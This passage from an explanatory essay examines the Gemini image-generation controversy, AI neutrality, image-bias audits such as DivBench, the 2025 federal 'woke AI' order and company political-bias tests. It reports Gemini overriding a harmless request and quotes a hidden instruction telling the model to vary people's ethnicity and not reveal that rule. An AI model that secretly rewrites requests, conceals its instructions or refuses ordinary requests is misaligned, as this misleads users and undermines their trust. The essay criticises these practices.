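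Alphabet's share price since then has been no better a guide to trust. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was approaching a value of $4 trillion by November 2025, helped by enthusiasm for its AI and signs of demand for its chips. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Pichai said on 28 October 2026 that the Gemini app had reached a billion users. The shares fell by about 10 per cent after the same results. Gadgety, an Israeli technology magazine, pointed to a loss on SpaceX, negative cash flow and lower earnings from Google's AI search, so the fall is poor evidence of a drop in public trust.

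User numbers seem a more promising measure, because people can leave a product they dislike. In his column of 24 February 2024, Douthat described the argument that there was no need to be afraid, because users would abandon Google's search bar if it gave Gemini-style results. He presented this as one of three possible reactions, and thought it depended on AI remaining little more than a better search engine.

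Users have not abandoned Gemini, whose app gained 350 million monthly users in the year to October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). But that growth doesn't show how users would respond to a biased product, because Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people within three weeks and patched some of the worst text answers within days. Most of the app's current users probably never saw the version that Silver wanted Google to withdraw.

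Google also puts Gemini in front of people who didn't seek it out. In May 2026, when the chatbot had 900 million users, The Philadelphia Inquirer described how Google had blended AI into all of its most important products. Someone may use Gemini every day to shorten emails and still distrust everything it says about abortion. A pollster would have to ask users whether they trust its answers, and would ideally have asked the same people in January 2024.

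## Whose values should a model follow?

Silver judged Gemini mainly by whether it did what its users asked. He objected to results "misaligned with the user's original request" (quoted in the newspaper digest *Centrist*, 2024). AI researchers call a system aligned when it does what is intended, often without saying whose intention they mean, but Silver was referring to the user's.

Silver's charges of inaccuracy, bias and concealment add three more duties. A chatbot should do what the user asks, get the facts right, favour no political side, and tell the user if the company's software has changed the request. Google's leaders said they wanted most of this too. In a memo to staff quoted by The Free Press, Pichai wrote that Google had always tried to give users "helpful, accurate, and unbiased information", a description that leaves out only disclosure. It is harder to say what a company should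 do when these duties conflict, or when none of them settles the matter.

Page and Brin's comparison of Google to a newspaper partly helps here. Readers expect a newspaper to get its facts right and to label its advertisements. But unlike a newspaper, a chatbot writes to order, and a user can reasonably ask Gemini for a one-sided brief for fossil fuels. To be even-handed, then, a chatbot should be as willing to argue the opposite case, and it shouldn't take sides on contested politics when it speaks for itself.

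### Three requests

A request for "a German soldier in 1943" is the easy case. The user named no race, but the date and the army make it almost certain that the soldier would be white. Germany did raise an Indian Legion of a few thousand men, but its army numbered in the millions, so a South Asian soldier should appear about once in several thousand pictures. A picture of a white man fits both the request and the facts, and it doesn't seem to favour any political party.

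"A nurse" is harder, because nurses don't all look alike. About seven in eight American nurses are women. A company could have its model always draw a woman, draw a man one time in eight, or draw men and women equally often, and any single picture would be realistic. The policies differ only over many pictures, and a user may see just four. A model that matched the American workforce would show four women 59 per cent of the time. The right proportions also depend on the country, especially for race, since most nurses in Manila are of a different race from most nurses in Oslo.

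Silver's standard does little to settle the nurse case. The user expressed no preference, and the facts allow any of the three policies. Political neutrality doesn't decide it either, because some people see four women as a stereotype while others see two men as social engineering. Only the duty of disclosure still clearly applies: if the software varies the nurses, Google should say so. Raghavan's defence that Google wanted variety where users had left the matter open is strongest here.

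If a user asks for the Founding Fathers cast as in *Hamilton*, the Broadway musical in which actors of colour play them, the model should follow the request even though it conflicts with history, because this user knows who the founders were and wants something else. A model that put historical accuracy above everything would have to refuse, repeating Gemini's mistake with the white scientist, when it overrode a clear and harmless instruction.

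Shaw and colleagues use *Hamilton* to question Raghavan's view that some cases "clearly" should not show a range of people. They argue that racially inaccurate pictures of historical figures can't always be a problem, since the public loved the show. That's true, but the audience for *Hamilton* chose to see a show with that casting, while Gemini's users asked for the Founding Fathers and weren't told that the pictures changed the founders' race.

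The *Hamilton* request is harder to handle if Gemini has to be even-handed. If it will draw a Black George Washington on request, should it also draw a white Martin Luther King? Some people will say no, because white performers spent generations playing Black characters to mock them. Others will say that both requests are harmless and that software should carry out both. Both sides agree that Gemini should treat comparable requests alike, but they disagree about whether these requests are comparable. Drawing both is probably the better policy, because Google then doesn't have to decide whether they are.

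On this reading, a model should follow an explicit request unless doing so would cause harm. Where the user leaves something open, the model should rely on the facts as far as possible. The company has to choose the rest, and critics of neutrality are referring to these choices.

### Can a default be neutral?

In interviews with The Free Press quoted by Mind Matters (2024), former Google employees said that no AI is neutral: "It's just a series of decisions that humans have made." If they are right, nobody can build the neutral model Silver was asking for.

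Those decisions needn't be deliberate. In an interview quoted in Stratechery's *Aggregator's AI Risk*, the investor Daniel Gross explained that a model becomes very sensitive to the last material it sees in training. A few words in the instructions to human raters can skew their judgments, and raters who can see one another's results will skew them further. Gross thought a company could end up with a slightly left-leaning model "without really thinking through it". This would fit Brin's account of Gemini's lean.

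Leaving the user's prompt unchanged doesn't produce a neutral result either. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in late January 2026. The prompts asked for "a human being", "a person", "an individual" or "someone", with the word "photorealistic" added. Each model received each prompt 400 times, which produced 3,200 pictures. Software then found the skin in each face, corrected for the lighting and compared the colour with standard skin-tone scales.

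Two years after an earlier Google model had struggled to draw white people, more than 96 per cent of the pictures from both Gemini and GPT showed people whom the analysis classed as white. That share doesn't match any obvious population, since about six in ten Americans are non-Hispanic white and the world's share is much lower. The people GPT drew had lighter skin than Gemini's. Given the same prompts, Gemini drew mostly women and GPT drew mostly men, so the two models can't both be neutral about sex.

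Balestrio used developer interfaces, so the companies' chatbots might give different results. But the audit shows a gap in Silver's standard. A company could pass on every request unaltered, conceal nothing, and still give its users a default that nobody would have chosen on purpose.

Friedrich and colleagues built DivBench, a test that counts errors in both directions. Of its 60 subjects, 20 leave sex and race open, such as a farmer or a professor; 20 fix the sex, such as a pope; and 20 fix the race, such as a samurai. The team had each of nine image models generate 100 pictures of every subject, 54,000 in all, and used another AI model to classify the people in them.

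The score, called F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the attributes shown that are correct for the subject, so it falls when a model over-corrects. Recall is the share of the possible attributes that the model shows, so it falls when variety is missing. If sex is the only attribute considered, a model that draws both male and female popes has a precision of one half and a recall of one, while a model that draws only male farmers has a precision of one and a recall of one half. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which is two thirds in both cases.

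Nearly all the models had high precision, but most had poor recall: over-correction had become less common than showing too little variety. Imagen 3, the model Google used to bring back pictures of people, mostly erred by showing too little variety. Adobe's Firefly was the exception. It over-corrected more than the others, but it also showed the most variety where variety belonged, and it ranked first overall.

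Firefly's win depends on a value judgment in the scoring. F1 treats a female pope and an unbroken run of male farmers as equally bad. Silver presumably wouldn't, because a female pope is factually wrong, while any one male farmer is plausible. Someone more worried about stereotypes could reply that people ask for farmers far more often than for popes. DivBench also sometimes treats facts as more settled than they are. For example, it labels a Roman legionary's race as fixed, although Rome recruited soldiers in North Africa and Syria as well as in Europe.

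The critics are right that somebody has to choose a model's defaults, but that doesn't make every choice equally good or prevent outsiders from checking a company's conduct. They can see whether the company shows users the rewritten prompt. Whatever the defaults are, they can also test how the model answers the same request about opposing political sides. Readers can likewise catch a newspaper inventing quotations, even though every newspaper has a point of view.

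DivBench also suggests that accuracy and variety conflict less than the argument over Gemini implied. Stable Diffusion 3.5 with context-aware prompt rewriting beat Firefly on both precision and recall. Silver's standard doesn't rule out such rewriting, as long as the company discloses it.

### Letting the user decide

A company has fewer values to choose if it can work out what the user wants. Mitchell argued in Time that Gemini could have tried to determine whether a user wanted historical or diverse pictures, and whether a request was ambiguous or malicious.

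Mitchell's approach would get the soldier and the *Hamilton* cast right, but the user who asks for a nurse has no further intention to discover. For such cases, she suggested elsewhere that the model could default to a "dream world", an idealised version of the present. Mowshowitz thought her system very reasonable, but he recognised that people would struggle to agree on whose dream world to use.

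Thompson preferred to let users choose among models. He wrote in Stratechery that Google and OpenAI may train their models to have any viewpoint they want, as long as there is an open market of alternatives. In his view, that market had to include open-source models, which other people can run and modify. This is a good answer to disagreements about values, but it does less for accuracy, because a false picture is still false even if a competitor offers a true one.

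Competition also helps only if the competitors differ. In early March 2024, Axios reported that Meta's image generator was making the same mistakes as Gemini. It drew Black popes and racially mixed Founding Fathers, and when asked for professional American football players, it drew only women.

Thompson discussed this report in *Aggregator's AI Risk*, where he argued that chatbots had created a new problem for Google. Search users who dislike one link can click on another, but a chatbot gives a single answer, which won't please everybody. He proposed that Google write many sets of hidden instructions, publish them all, and choose the best set for each user based on their interests, location and preferences. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, also suggested tailoring answers to the user.

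Publishing the instructions would have been a real change. Stratechery reprinted a text that a user claimed to have extracted from Gemini. In that text, the instruction to vary people's sex and ethnicity ended with an order not to "mention or reveal these guidelines".

Personalized answers would work well for the nurse, because a user in Manila could get Filipino nurses without asking for them. They would work badly for the soldier, whose likely race doesn't depend on who is asking. They would be worse still for political questions, because a company that gives a conservative and a progressive each a flattering answer treats them alike but may mislead both. Mowshowitz objected to putting people in bubbles, and Thompson conceded that personalized answers might be better than existing algorithms at giving people what they want to see. Mowshowitz was happier for a model to adopt a viewpoint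 when a user explicitly asks for it, which keeps the user aware of the slant.

Shaw and colleagues would rather have the software argue with its users a little. They drew on agonistic pluralism, the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's view that a democracy should give conflict a productive outlet instead of trying to end it. Their interface works like this:

1. The user enters a subject, and the software finds related Wikipedia pages.
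2. It ranks the pages by how contested they seem, dividing the number of edits by the number of editors.
3. A language model turns passages from the most contested pages into interpretations that challenge what an average person would picture, each with a source and a reason.
4. The user chooses an interpretation, or edits one, and only then gets a full set of pictures.

In a test of the new interface, 29 students each made a collage of ten pictures on a subject such as Jesus or the Second World War. They started with a plain image generator, then tried to improve the collage with the new interface, with one that suggested extra details, and with one that rewrote prompts under the alleged DALL-E instruction.

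Secret rewriting did not even do much to broaden people's minds. With the plain generator, 98 per cent of the pictures that students added showed something they already had in mind, compared with 95 per cent with rewriting and 67 per cent with the new interface. Students also felt less in control with rewriting than with the plain generator, and 86 per cent ranked the new interface above it for control. One student, shown a racially diverse Chinese Communist Revolution, thought "modern people were slapped into the wrong time period".

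The study is small, and all the students came from one American university, but it supports Silver's complaint that companies shouldn't alter requests behind users' backs. The new interface's designers instructed it to challenge people's assumptions, so it isn't neutral, but it does this openly and leaves the final choice to the user. It is also slow, and someone who needs a picture of a nurse for a leaflet may not want to discuss nursing first.

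### Rules and tests since 2025

The US government adopted a version of this standard for its own purchases in July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its opening section cites an unnamed model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. One, "truth-seeking," requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy. It applies to requests for facts and analysis, so it shouldn't stop anyone from asking for an image of the cast of *Hamilton*.

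The principle of "ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Disclosure can therefore excuse a slant, but Silver objected to both the slant and the secrecy. The order's only example of a dogma to avoid is DEI, which is odd in a rule about neutrality. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put the principles into their contracts. The rules cover only what agencies buy, so companies can still sell the public a chatbot with any politics.

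Gemini's pictures were notorious long before they appeared in the order, so their inclusion isn't evidence that Silver's essay had any influence. Silver has continued to discuss AI and politics, but more broadly. His interview in ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power* covered how AI could affect elections and political decision-making.

The companies have written their own rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them to have no agenda and to take an objective point of view by default. Google's published approach to the Gemini app puts the user's directions first and asks for a balanced account of political topics unless the user wants a particular view. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares the model's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. It says Claude should generally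 keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself but avoid false balance where the evidence is clear. The rule against false balance would have covered the question that compared Hitler with Elon Musk's memes.

Anthropic has also run the kind of test that could have helped settle the dispute over Gemini's refusals. In November 2025 it published results from 1,350 pairs of requests, each approaching the same topic from opposing political sides. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97 per cent of pairs, its own Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 per cent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 per cent. A Claude model did the grading, so the few points between the top models mean little, but Llama's much lower score is harder to dismiss.

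OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, using about 500 questions on 100 topics. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies to real users showed any political bias. That figure counts every reply, including recipes and spreadsheet formulas, so it makes bias on political topics look rarer than it is.
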